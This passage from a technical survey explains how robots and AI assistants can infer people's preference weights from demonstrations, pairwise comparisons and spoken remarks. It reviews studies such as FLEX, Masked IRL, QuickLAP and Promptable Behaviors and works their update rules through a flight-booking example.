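This weakens the case for judging words by choices. Her choices are the better guide if the aim is to predict what she will book. If the aim is to spend her money as she would on reflection, her stated figure may be better, although she may not have thought carefully about a figure she gave to fill a blank. More evidence of either kind wouldn't settle which to follow, but the assistant can point out the conflict and ask her.

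### Acting to get something done and acting to teach

People also behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), modelled a teacher who picks paths according to what an observer would infer from them:

P(path | w) ∝ P(w | path)^α

Here P(w | path) is the posterior of an observer who thinks the person is simply doing the task, and α measures how strongly the teacher favours informative paths. At α = 0 every path is equally likely.

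In the first of two experiments with 60 participants each, people moved across a grid to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal themselves, and others for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For each of two goals, the researchers counted how many times out of three a participant took the path that best distinguished that goal from the others. The average was 1.82 for people showing a partner and 1.05 for people just doing the task.

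The second experiment was closer to teaching weights. Crossing a tile of a given colour either lost two points or had no effect on the score, and the participants knew which colours were safe. Those who were just doing the task took efficient routes to the goal. Those who were showing it went back and forth over safe tiles of several colours, returning to squares they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. The two groups earned similar rewards. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumed that everyone was just doing the task, learned the true rewards better from the people who were showing it.

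In other tasks, the person must give up some immediate reward to teach the learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and a robot doesn't know θ. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 of either item or 50 of each. If she values a paperclip at 0.49, making two staples earns her 1.02 and making one of each earns her 1. But after seeing two staples, the robot would make 90 more staples, worth 45.9 to her, and after seeing one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later.

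Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by 50 of both is worth 51, so she should switch between them at θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, she should make one of each for any θ from 41/92 to 51/92. A person thinking only of her own two items would do so only at exactly 0.5. A robot that assumed she was thinking this way would conclude that she valued the items equally, when she might value one up to 24% more than the other. The difference doesn't matter for this robot's three options, but it would if the robot later had to make finer tradeoffs.

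They also compared the two styles in simulated navigation, using 500 random reward functions. A demonstrator acting for her own benefit went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. A demonstrator who was teaching visited several good areas, and the robot learned more accurate rewards. Teaching worked better with both three features and ten, but on two of the three measures its advantage was larger with three. This is some evidence against the idea that actions become more effective relative to language as domains grow, although the experiment tested only how well a program teaches by demonstration.

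### Misreading the intention

If people teach deliberately, a learner could benefit from assuming that they do. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the learner's assumption is wrong. In their example, a robot must learn whether it may cross the grass. If crossing is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere crosses half the time, while a person who is teaching always crosses, to show that it is allowed. Both keep to the pavement if the grass is forbidden.

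Suppose the robot initially thinks grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes she was just walking, it gives a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed. If it assumes she was teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. Wrongly assuming she was just walking makes the robot's conclusion too weak, though still in the right direction, while wrongly assuming she was teaching may make it certain of something false.

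Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. They ranked the four combinations from best to worst:

1. The person teaches, and the robot expects teaching.
2. The person teaches, and the robot takes her actions at face value.
3. The person just does the task, and the robot takes her actions at face value.
4. The person just does the task, and the robot expects teaching.

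The proof follows from the definitions of the behaviours. The first combination is at least as good as the second because expecting teaching is the robot's best response to a teacher. The second is at least as good as the third because a teacher is someone who improves on ordinary behaviour for a robot that takes actions at face value. The third is at least as good as the fourth because taking actions at face value is the best response to someone who isn't teaching.

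They then tested the robots on the data from the coloured tiles. As predicted, misreading ordinary behaviour as teaching did more harm than misreading teaching as ordinary behaviour. But even with people instructed to teach, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the other, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Part of the reason is that not everyone taught the way the model describes. The teaching model fitted better than the ordinary one for only 70% of those people. The demonstrators in Sumers and colleagues' later experiment also mostly just collected points. When Milli and Dragan simulated a mixture of people who taught and people who didn't, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the result with real people, so they must have departed from the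 model in other ways too.

A model that combined teaching with ordinary behaviour predicted the participants' moves far better than a model of either alone, but a robot that used it was no better at inferring the rewards. A model can get better at predicting moves and worse at inferring rewards, because prediction depends on getting common behaviour right and inference depends on how behaviour differs between people with different rewards.

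These results are consistent with the pragmatic listener's success in the mushroom task, because the literal listener there only followed instructions, whereas both of Milli and Dragan's robots inferred rewards from what they saw. Together, the studies suggest that a learner should treat an action as evidence of what the person wants, but be cautious about assuming that she chose it to communicate.

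People can state their intention more easily than most of what the learner has to assume about them. A traveller can say "I'm booking this one to show you what I like" or "Don't read anything into this, I was in a hurry". The assistant can use such a remark to choose which model to start from, much as the mushroom listener could infer from the type of message how far ahead a speaker was thinking. But the remark doesn't show how the traveller teaches. Milli and Dragan's robot correctly assumed that the people in the teaching group had been asked to teach, and it still gained nothing from expecting them to.

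## Systems that learn from demonstrations and language together

A traveller can convey her preferences to an assistant both by booking flights and by talking about them, so the assistant's designer has to decide what her bookings and her words may each change. Her words could determine which features the assistant considers while her bookings set the weights, or her words could change the weights as well. Lin and colleagues' learner treated a request as partly pointing at a flight and partly describing a taste, and both kinds of evidence changed the same weights. Later systems for robots divide the roles of language and demonstrations in several ways.

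### Words choose the features and demonstrations set the weights

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, a system that uses demonstrations and language for separate jobs. Someone who carries a cup of coffee in a wide arc around a laptop may be protecting the laptop or may want the cup near a bowl on the far side of the table. A robot that sees only the arc can't tell which. If the person also says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the robot learns which object matters and roughly why.

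The robot needs a list of features and a weight for each. FLEX uses a remark from the user to revise the list, then fits the weights to demonstrations with the noisy choice model. The robot plans the best path under the new weights, the user watches and comments, and the cycle repeats.

A language model revises the list in three steps:

- ADD: The model checks whether the existing features explain the remark. If they don't, it names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code that computes it.
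- GENERALIZE: The model works out the purpose of the remark and broadens any feature that is too narrow for it. Distance to the laptop might become distance to any electronic device.
- MASK: The model goes through the features one at a time and removes those the robot doesn't need, such as distance to the bowl.

ADD comes first so that the other steps can work on the new feature, and MASK comes last so that the model evaluates each feature in its final form.

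The paper describes a coffee-carrying robot that receives five corrections. At first the only object on the table is a bowl. The user wrongly thinks it matters and says "Go near the bowl," so the robot starts taking it into account. When a laptop appears, she says "Don't spill on my laptop," and the robot takes that into account too. Then the bowl and the laptop end up in the same place, so the robot tries to both approach and avoid that spot until she tells it to ignore the bowl.

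Next, a phone lies beside the laptop. The robot has learned to avoid only laptops, but any path that avoids the laptop also avoids the phone, so it behaves exactly as it would if it avoided all electronics. The user has nothing to correct until someone takes the laptop away and the robot carries the coffee over the phone. She says "Don't spill on my phone too," and the robot broadens its laptop feature to cover all electronics.

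### What the FLEX experiments tested

The researchers first ran FLEX on a nine-by-nine grid in seven scenarios, each needing a different combination of edits. In the kitchen version, a simulated user said, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The user wanted the robot to avoid the stove and a hot kettle, and didn't care about the fridge. Scores range from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

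FLEX was compared with ALGAE, an earlier method that only adds features. Another system listed as many features as it could and masked the irrelevant ones, and another asked the language model for a complete new list in a single request.

| Edits needed | ALGAE | List everything, then mask | Single request | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
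| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalize | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalize | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

ALGAE did as well as FLEX when a feature was missing, but scored only 0.59 when the robot had to extend a warning about the stove to the kettle. Making the whole edit in a single request to the language model FLEX uses was much less consistent than FLEX, so splitting the edit into steps helped. In a separate check of 105 trials per step, ADD made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7% and MASK 3.8%.

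In these scenarios, a robot does well if it generalises as most people would. A traveller who says "Never book me through Chicago again" may hate winter delays, large airports or one particular terminal, and a system like FLEX would have to guess which. The paper acknowledges that the language model's common sense works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones.

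The researchers also simulated a robot arm that carried coffee past electronics, a lit candle past paper products, and a bowling ball past fragile dishes. FLEX learned the user's reward within one or two corrections and kept performing well through all five. The other systems got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections, five in a row for each of three systems. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for doing the task, understanding what they meant and leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. FLEX scored significantly higher than the system that lists everything and masks only for understanding what they meant. The researchers had given each participant a target path to match, so none of them was conveying their own preference. The researchers later tried the corrections on a physical robot, using demonstrations recorded by experts.

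These experiments all compare ways of editing a feature list. Every system in them fitted its weights to demonstrations, so the experiments can't show whether demonstrations set weights better than language would have. FLEX assumes that they do. It models a user's remarks as depending on which features matter to her, not on how much they matter. When she says "Stay *even further* away from the laptop," FLEX therefore discards "even further", which the paper lists as a limitation. An assistant built the same way would respond to "I'd pay $140 to avoid a stop" by adding the number of stops to its feature list. It would discard the $140 and then try to estimate that figure from her bookings.

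### Using a demonstration to interpret an instruction

Some remarks are too vague to pick out a feature. If a user says "Stay away" while a laptop, a table and a person are all nearby, the robot can't tell which one she means. *Masked IRL* uses her demonstration to find out. A language model receives her words, the path she demonstrated, and the shortest path between the same two points. It suggests a more specific instruction that would explain why the two paths differ. If she took a detour around the laptop, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the laptop." If several interpretations fit, the robot trains on all of them.

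The language model then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene, such as the position of the laptop, are relevant to the instruction. FLEX removes irrelevant features from a weighted sum, but the reward function here is a neural network that reads all 19 numbers. The researchers therefore trained it with an extra penalty:

penalty = Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with number j disturbed) − r(s)|

Here s is the state of the scene, and mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The penalty grows when disturbing an irrelevant number changes the reward, so training pushes the network to ignore irrelevant numbers.

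Suppose a traveller has made five bookings, all nonstop and in the morning, and says "I hate changing planes." The penalty would discourage the assistant from attributing her choices to the departure time. Setting irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but if the language model wrongly marked a useful number as irrelevant, the assistant would lose that information completely. With a penalty, strong evidence from the bookings can still outweigh that mistake.

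Masked IRL outperformed earlier methods that combine language with demonstrations by up to 15% and needed fewer demonstrations. But in its main simulation, each of five features had a weight of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where all weights are 0. Any two features that mattered therefore mattered equally. The gains come from learning which features matter and in which direction, and the simulated users had no finer tradeoffs to convey.

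A learner can also prompt people for the missing explanation. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), people say which example they prefer and which features of an example they like.

### Written rules as features

A company training a language model can divide the work similarly. It writes rules, such as "a refusal should not be judgemental", and has another model score how well each answer follows each rule. These scores are the answer's features. The company then uses comparisons between better and worse answers to fit a weight for each rule. OpenAI described a method of this kind, called rule-based rewards, in 2024.

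The comparisons show how much weight each principle should get relative to the others, which a list of principles leaves out. The people who rank the answers therefore set the tradeoffs, even if someone else wrote the principles. Suppose one answer scores 1.0 for honesty and 0.4 for helpfulness, and another scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the company ranks the first answer higher, 0.2 of honesty must be worth at least 0.5 of helpfulness, so honesty needs at least 2.5 times the weight. A choice between two flights gives the same kind of inequality.

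Developers have since trained models on rubrics, which are checklists written for a particular task. If the person writing a rubric assigns points to each item by hand, the tradeoffs come from those numbers instead of comparisons. The tradeoffs can then reflect the errors people make when they rate importance directly, such as giving an item the same points whether answers differ on it a little or a lot.

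### Letting words move the weights

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets a remark change the weights as well as select the features. In its main example, a partly self-driving car comes too close to a traffic cone. The driver nudges the steering wheel and says "Stay far from the cones!" The nudge moves the car away from the cone, but also away from the centre of the lane and perhaps towards a puddle. A learner given only the nudge might infer that the driver dislikes the centre of the lane.

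QuickLAP queries a language model twice. The first query asks which features the remark is about. The second asks how far each of those weights should move, and how confident the model is. Both queries also describe what the physical correction did and what the current weights are. With the terms rearranged, the update for each feature is

new weight = old weight + V / (V + S) × (μ + S Δφ)

Here Δφ is how much the correction changed the feature, and μ is the change in weight that the language model suggests. S is the variance of that suggestion, which is small when the model is confident. V is the variance of the learner's prior for the weight. V is close to zero for features the remark isn't about, so their weights barely change.

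If the language model assigns no confidence to its suggestion, S is very large and the weight moves by V Δφ, as it would from the correction alone. If the model assigns full confidence, S is near zero and the weight moves by μ, regardless of the correction.

Suppose the assistant uses weights of −1 for every $100 of fare and −0.6 for every stop, so it thinks avoiding a stop is worth $60 to the traveller. It is about to book a $300 one-stop flight. She switches the booking to a $420 nonstop and says "I hate changing planes." Her correction raises the fare by 1.2 units ($120) and removes one stop. The table uses V = 0.5 for any weight that is free to move, and a suggested change of −0.8 in the weight on stops.

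| What the assistant uses | Weight on fare | Weight on stops | Value of avoiding a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | −1.0 | −0.60 | $60 |
| The correction only | −0.4 | −1.10 | $275 |
| The correction, with the fare weight held still | −1.0 | −1.10 | $110 |
| The correction and a fairly confident suggestion (S = 0.5) | −1.0 | −1.25 | $125 |
| A certain suggestion (S = 0) | −1.0 | −1.40 | $140 |

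From the correction alone, the assistant infers both that she hates stops and that she hardly minds paying, so its estimate rises far above her true value of $140. Her remark shows that the correction wasn't about the fare, and this alone removes most of the error, bringing the estimate down to $110.

The last row is exact only because the example assumes a perfect suggestion. "I hate changing planes" contains no amount, so the language model has to estimate one from the tone, the correction and general knowledge. If it had suggested −2 with certainty, the assistant would have treated avoiding a stop as worth $260. The method assumes that the suggestions are right on average and that the model's confidence is meaningful. Abi Nader and colleagues describe calibrating language models as an open problem.

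A correction also gives less precise information here than a choice from a menu. Under the noisy choice model, a choice that the current weights already predict hardly changes them, whereas in this update a given correction moves a weight by the same amount however well the current weights explain it. The learner therefore depends on the person to stop correcting it once it behaves well.

### Corrections with and without words

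Abi Nader and colleagues measured the squared difference between the learned and true weights after rescaling both, so the measure depends on the ratios between weights, not their overall size. It tests tradeoffs more directly than counting correct choices does.

In a simulated task with a robot arm, language helped much more when it suggested how much to change the feature weights than when it only selected which weights could change. The error was 0.102 for a learner that used only physical corrections, 0.100 when words selected the features, and 0.044 when they also suggested amounts.

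Selecting features helped more in simulated driving. On a road with a cone and a puddle, the error was 0.59 with corrections alone, 0.30 when words also selected the features, and 0.08 with the full QuickLAP method. Across four roads, QuickLAP was more accurate after one correction than either simpler learner was after four.

Another version updated the weights from the language model's suggestions alone and left the correction out of the formula. It did as well as the full method in both simulations, with an error of 0.043 for the robot arm and 0.202 on the most complicated road, compared with 0.044 and 0.206. The correction still contributed through the language model, which had read a description of it before making its suggestions. When the researchers withheld that description, the results got worse. Because the suggestions already combined both channels, including the correction in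 the formula added little.

The simulated users also made remarks that closely matched the features, such as "Steer clear of the cone," along with a few vaguer ones. But in a study of 15 real, non-expert drivers, some said things like "move to the right lane," which names an action and matches no feature. In such cases QuickLAP relies more on the steering. Its error, measured this time on the car's behaviour, was significantly lower than that of both the corrections-only learner and the version that ignored the correction in its formula. The drivers also ranked it first.

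One driver said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle by mistake, and QuickLAP limited the effect of the mistake by weighing the two signals. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model inferred the intended word because there was a cone on the road and no coin.

The results show that a correction is useful when the accompanying words are imprecise. Because the researchers had shown participants the behaviour to teach, as in the FLEX study, they didn't test how well people would convey a tradeoff of their own.

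MAPLE (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) uses a language model to build a distribution over preference functions from spoken or written feedback and from rankings of pairs of trajectories. It then chooses questions that reduce its uncertainty.

### Remarks that compare

A person can also respond to a single option by saying how it should change, as in "move farther from the stove." Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) built a robot that learns a reward function from such remarks (*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*). Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended this work so that the robot also chooses which movement to show next (*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*).

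The researchers first trained two neural networks on pairs of robot movements, each pair with a sentence describing how the second movement differed from the first. One network turns a movement into a list of numbers φ, and the other turns a sentence into a list ψ of the same length. Training aligns ψ with the difference between the two movements' φ, so adding ψ to the first movement's φ represents that movement after the change the sentence describes.

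When a user then comments on a movement, the robot treats the remark as two kinds of choice. She prefers the improved movement to the one she saw. She also presumably prefers it to the improvements she could have asked for and didn't. If the reward is a weighted sum, these become

w · ψ ≥ 0 and w · (ψ − ψ′) ≥ 0

where ψ′ is any other remark she might have made. The robot uses the noisy choice model for both, so neither inequality is strict.

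The first inequality gives only the direction of a preference, while the second gives evidence about a tradeoff the speaker never mentioned. Suppose the traveller looks at a two-stop flight and says "fewer stops" when she could have said "cheaper." She doesn't say how large either improvement would be, so the assistant has to assume the sizes. If it assumes one stop fewer and $100 less, it concludes that avoiding a stop is worth more than $100 to her. If it assumes one stop fewer and $200 less, it concludes that avoiding a stop is worth more than $200, which is false.

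The robot fills them in somewhat arbitrarily. Training pushes every learned step ψ towards the same length, so the steps for "a bit faster" and "much faster" can differ in direction but hardly in size. A person's choice of remark also depends on what she has just seen. If the robot already moves at the right speed, she won't mention speed, however much she cares about it. Hirota and colleagues account for this when they choose the next movement to show. Their model assumes that a remark is more likely the better it matches the gap between the movement shown and the user's ideal one. They then show the movement whose likely response has the highest information gain, a rule that Bıyık and colleagues proposed for learning from choices.

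Remembering earlier remarks was important. When the robot applied each remark only to its latest movement, it improved at first but could get stuck alternating between good but suboptimal movements. Similarly, a travel assistant might respond to "cheaper" with a two-stop flight, to "fewer stops" with an expensive nonstop, and to the next "cheaper" with the two-stop flight again. If it used all three remarks together, it could infer that the traveller's ideal lies between the two flights.

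In simulation, Hirota and colleagues compared remarks about a movement's features with choices between pairs of movements. The learner that received remarks got better at predicting the user's preferences after fewer questions, and choosing which movement to show improved it further. Part of the reason is that a remark can carry more information than a choice. In one of the two simulations, users could comment on five features, with two directions for each, so a remark carried at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while a choice between two movements carries at most one bit.

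However, the pairs were random. The results on adaptive questions showed that a well-chosen pair can be far more informative, and the study didn't compare its chosen movements with chosen pairs. Interpreting the remarks also required advance training on hundreds of movements and sentences about the relevant features, so the system would have had more trouble understanding a user who cared about something else.

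The researchers then had ten people teach a real robot arm to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Participants rated the method that learned from their remarks 23.9% higher on average than the one that used pairwise choices, and it took 11.3% less time. In a test with ten other people, choosing which movement to show, instead of showing random ones, raised the scores by a further 8.31%. These scores reflect how people felt about the system, so they aren't evidence of how accurately it learned their tradeoffs.

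### Demonstrations, comparisons and instructions on one task

In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) estimated the same reward weights separately from demonstrations, comparisons and instructions. Their simulated robot searches a house for an object while balancing five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects, and staying safe. The researchers trained it on random combinations of weights, so a user can change its behaviour by changing the five weights, without retraining it. A user in a hurry might put all the weight on time. Someone with a sleeping child would put most of it on safety, so that the robot doesn't bump into things.

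The robot can estimate the weights from a demonstration by finding the weights under which it would most likely have taken the same actions. It can also ask people to compare two paths, or two groups of paths. The robot produces all the paths in a group with the same weights, which makes the difference in priorities easier to see. For instructions, the researchers described the task and the objectives to ChatGPT and asked it to turn the user's sentence into weights.

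They collected feedback for five scenarios, each of which prioritised one or two objectives, and used cosine similarity to compare the estimated weights with weights set by experts. Cosine similarity is 1 when all the ratios between weights are right and 0 when the two sets of weights have no objective in common. They also asked people to pick which of two paths suited a scenario better, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

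| Evidence from the user | Paths watched | Similarity to experts' weights | Chosen as the better match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | – | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| 20 pairs | 40 | 0.356 | – |
| 50 pairs | 100 | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| 500 pairs | 1,000 | 0.897 | – |
| 10 pairs of groups of two | 40 | 0.793 | – |
| 25 pairs of groups of two | 100 | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| 10 pairs of groups of five | 100 | 0.862 | 58.8% |
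| One instruction | 0 | 0.614 | 60.0% |

The most accurate weights came from comparisons between groups of two, and the instruction did worse than a single demonstration. This result is some of the most direct support for the idea that actions and choices convey weights more precisely than words. The figure for instructions comes from the best of four ways of prompting ChatGPT, and the worst scored 0.482.

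A learner that ignored the user and gave all five objectives equal weight would always score at least 0.45, and it would score 0.63 if the experts had split the weight evenly between two objectives. ChatGPT may therefore have done little better than an equal split, and 50 ordinary pairs left the robot with worse weights than if it had not tried to learn. Comparisons produced good weights only when the robot presented them well. With 100 paths to watch in each case, similarity rose from 0.358 for single pairs to 0.935 for groups of two.

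Even a similarity of 0.935 allows large errors in a tradeoff. If the true weights on two objectives are 0.7 and 0.3 and the robot estimates 0.5 for each, the similarity is still 0.93, although the first objective matters 2.3 times as much as the second.

In people's judgements, paths based on the instruction came second, ahead of those based on the demonstration, although the demonstration gave weights closer to the experts'. Distinguishing a hurried robot from a quiet one probably requires only a rough idea of the priorities, which one sentence can convey. Writing that sentence also takes the user far less time than watching 100 paths.

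The study is an uneven test of words against actions. A user gave one instruction but up to 500 comparisons, and a language model from 2023 interpreted the instruction. The instructions were ordinary requests, not answers to questions about how much of one objective to give up for another. The study always used five objectives, so it can't show whether the gap between the two channels would grow with more objectives.

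### Matching the design to what the learner lacks

The best way to combine the two channels depends on what the learner doesn't yet know.

| What the learner doesn't know | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Which features matter | Let words edit the feature list, as in FLEX |
| What a vague remark refers to | Read it alongside a demonstration, as in Masked IRL |
| Which effect of a correction the person wanted | Let words hold the other weights still, as in QuickLAP |
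| How much each known feature matters | Ask for comparisons designed to separate the likely weights |
| An amount the person already knows | Ask for the amount and use it directly |

Since a missing feature can distort the other weights, an assistant shouldn't drop departure time just because the traveller says "I only care about the fare and the number of stops." It can keep a little uncertainty about the features she dismissed, as QuickLAP does by giving unmentioned weights a small but nonzero variance. If her bookings keep contradicting what she said, the assistant can ask whether something else matters to her.

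Once the list is right, comparisons are a good way to learn weights that she can't put into numbers. The assistant can show her flights that differ only in the features she named, unlike bookings, where everything changes at once.

None of these systems was tested with people who stated an exchange rate. FLEX would discard it, and the learned steps of comparative feedback could capture little of it. QuickLAP's formula could use it almost exactly. If the traveller says "I'd pay $140 to avoid a stop" while the assistant's estimate is $60, the right change in the weight on stops is −0.8, which a language model given the current weights could find by subtraction. The model could report high confidence because the traveller gave the number herself. After "I hate changing planes", it should report much lower confidence, so that her choice of flight has more influence on the update.
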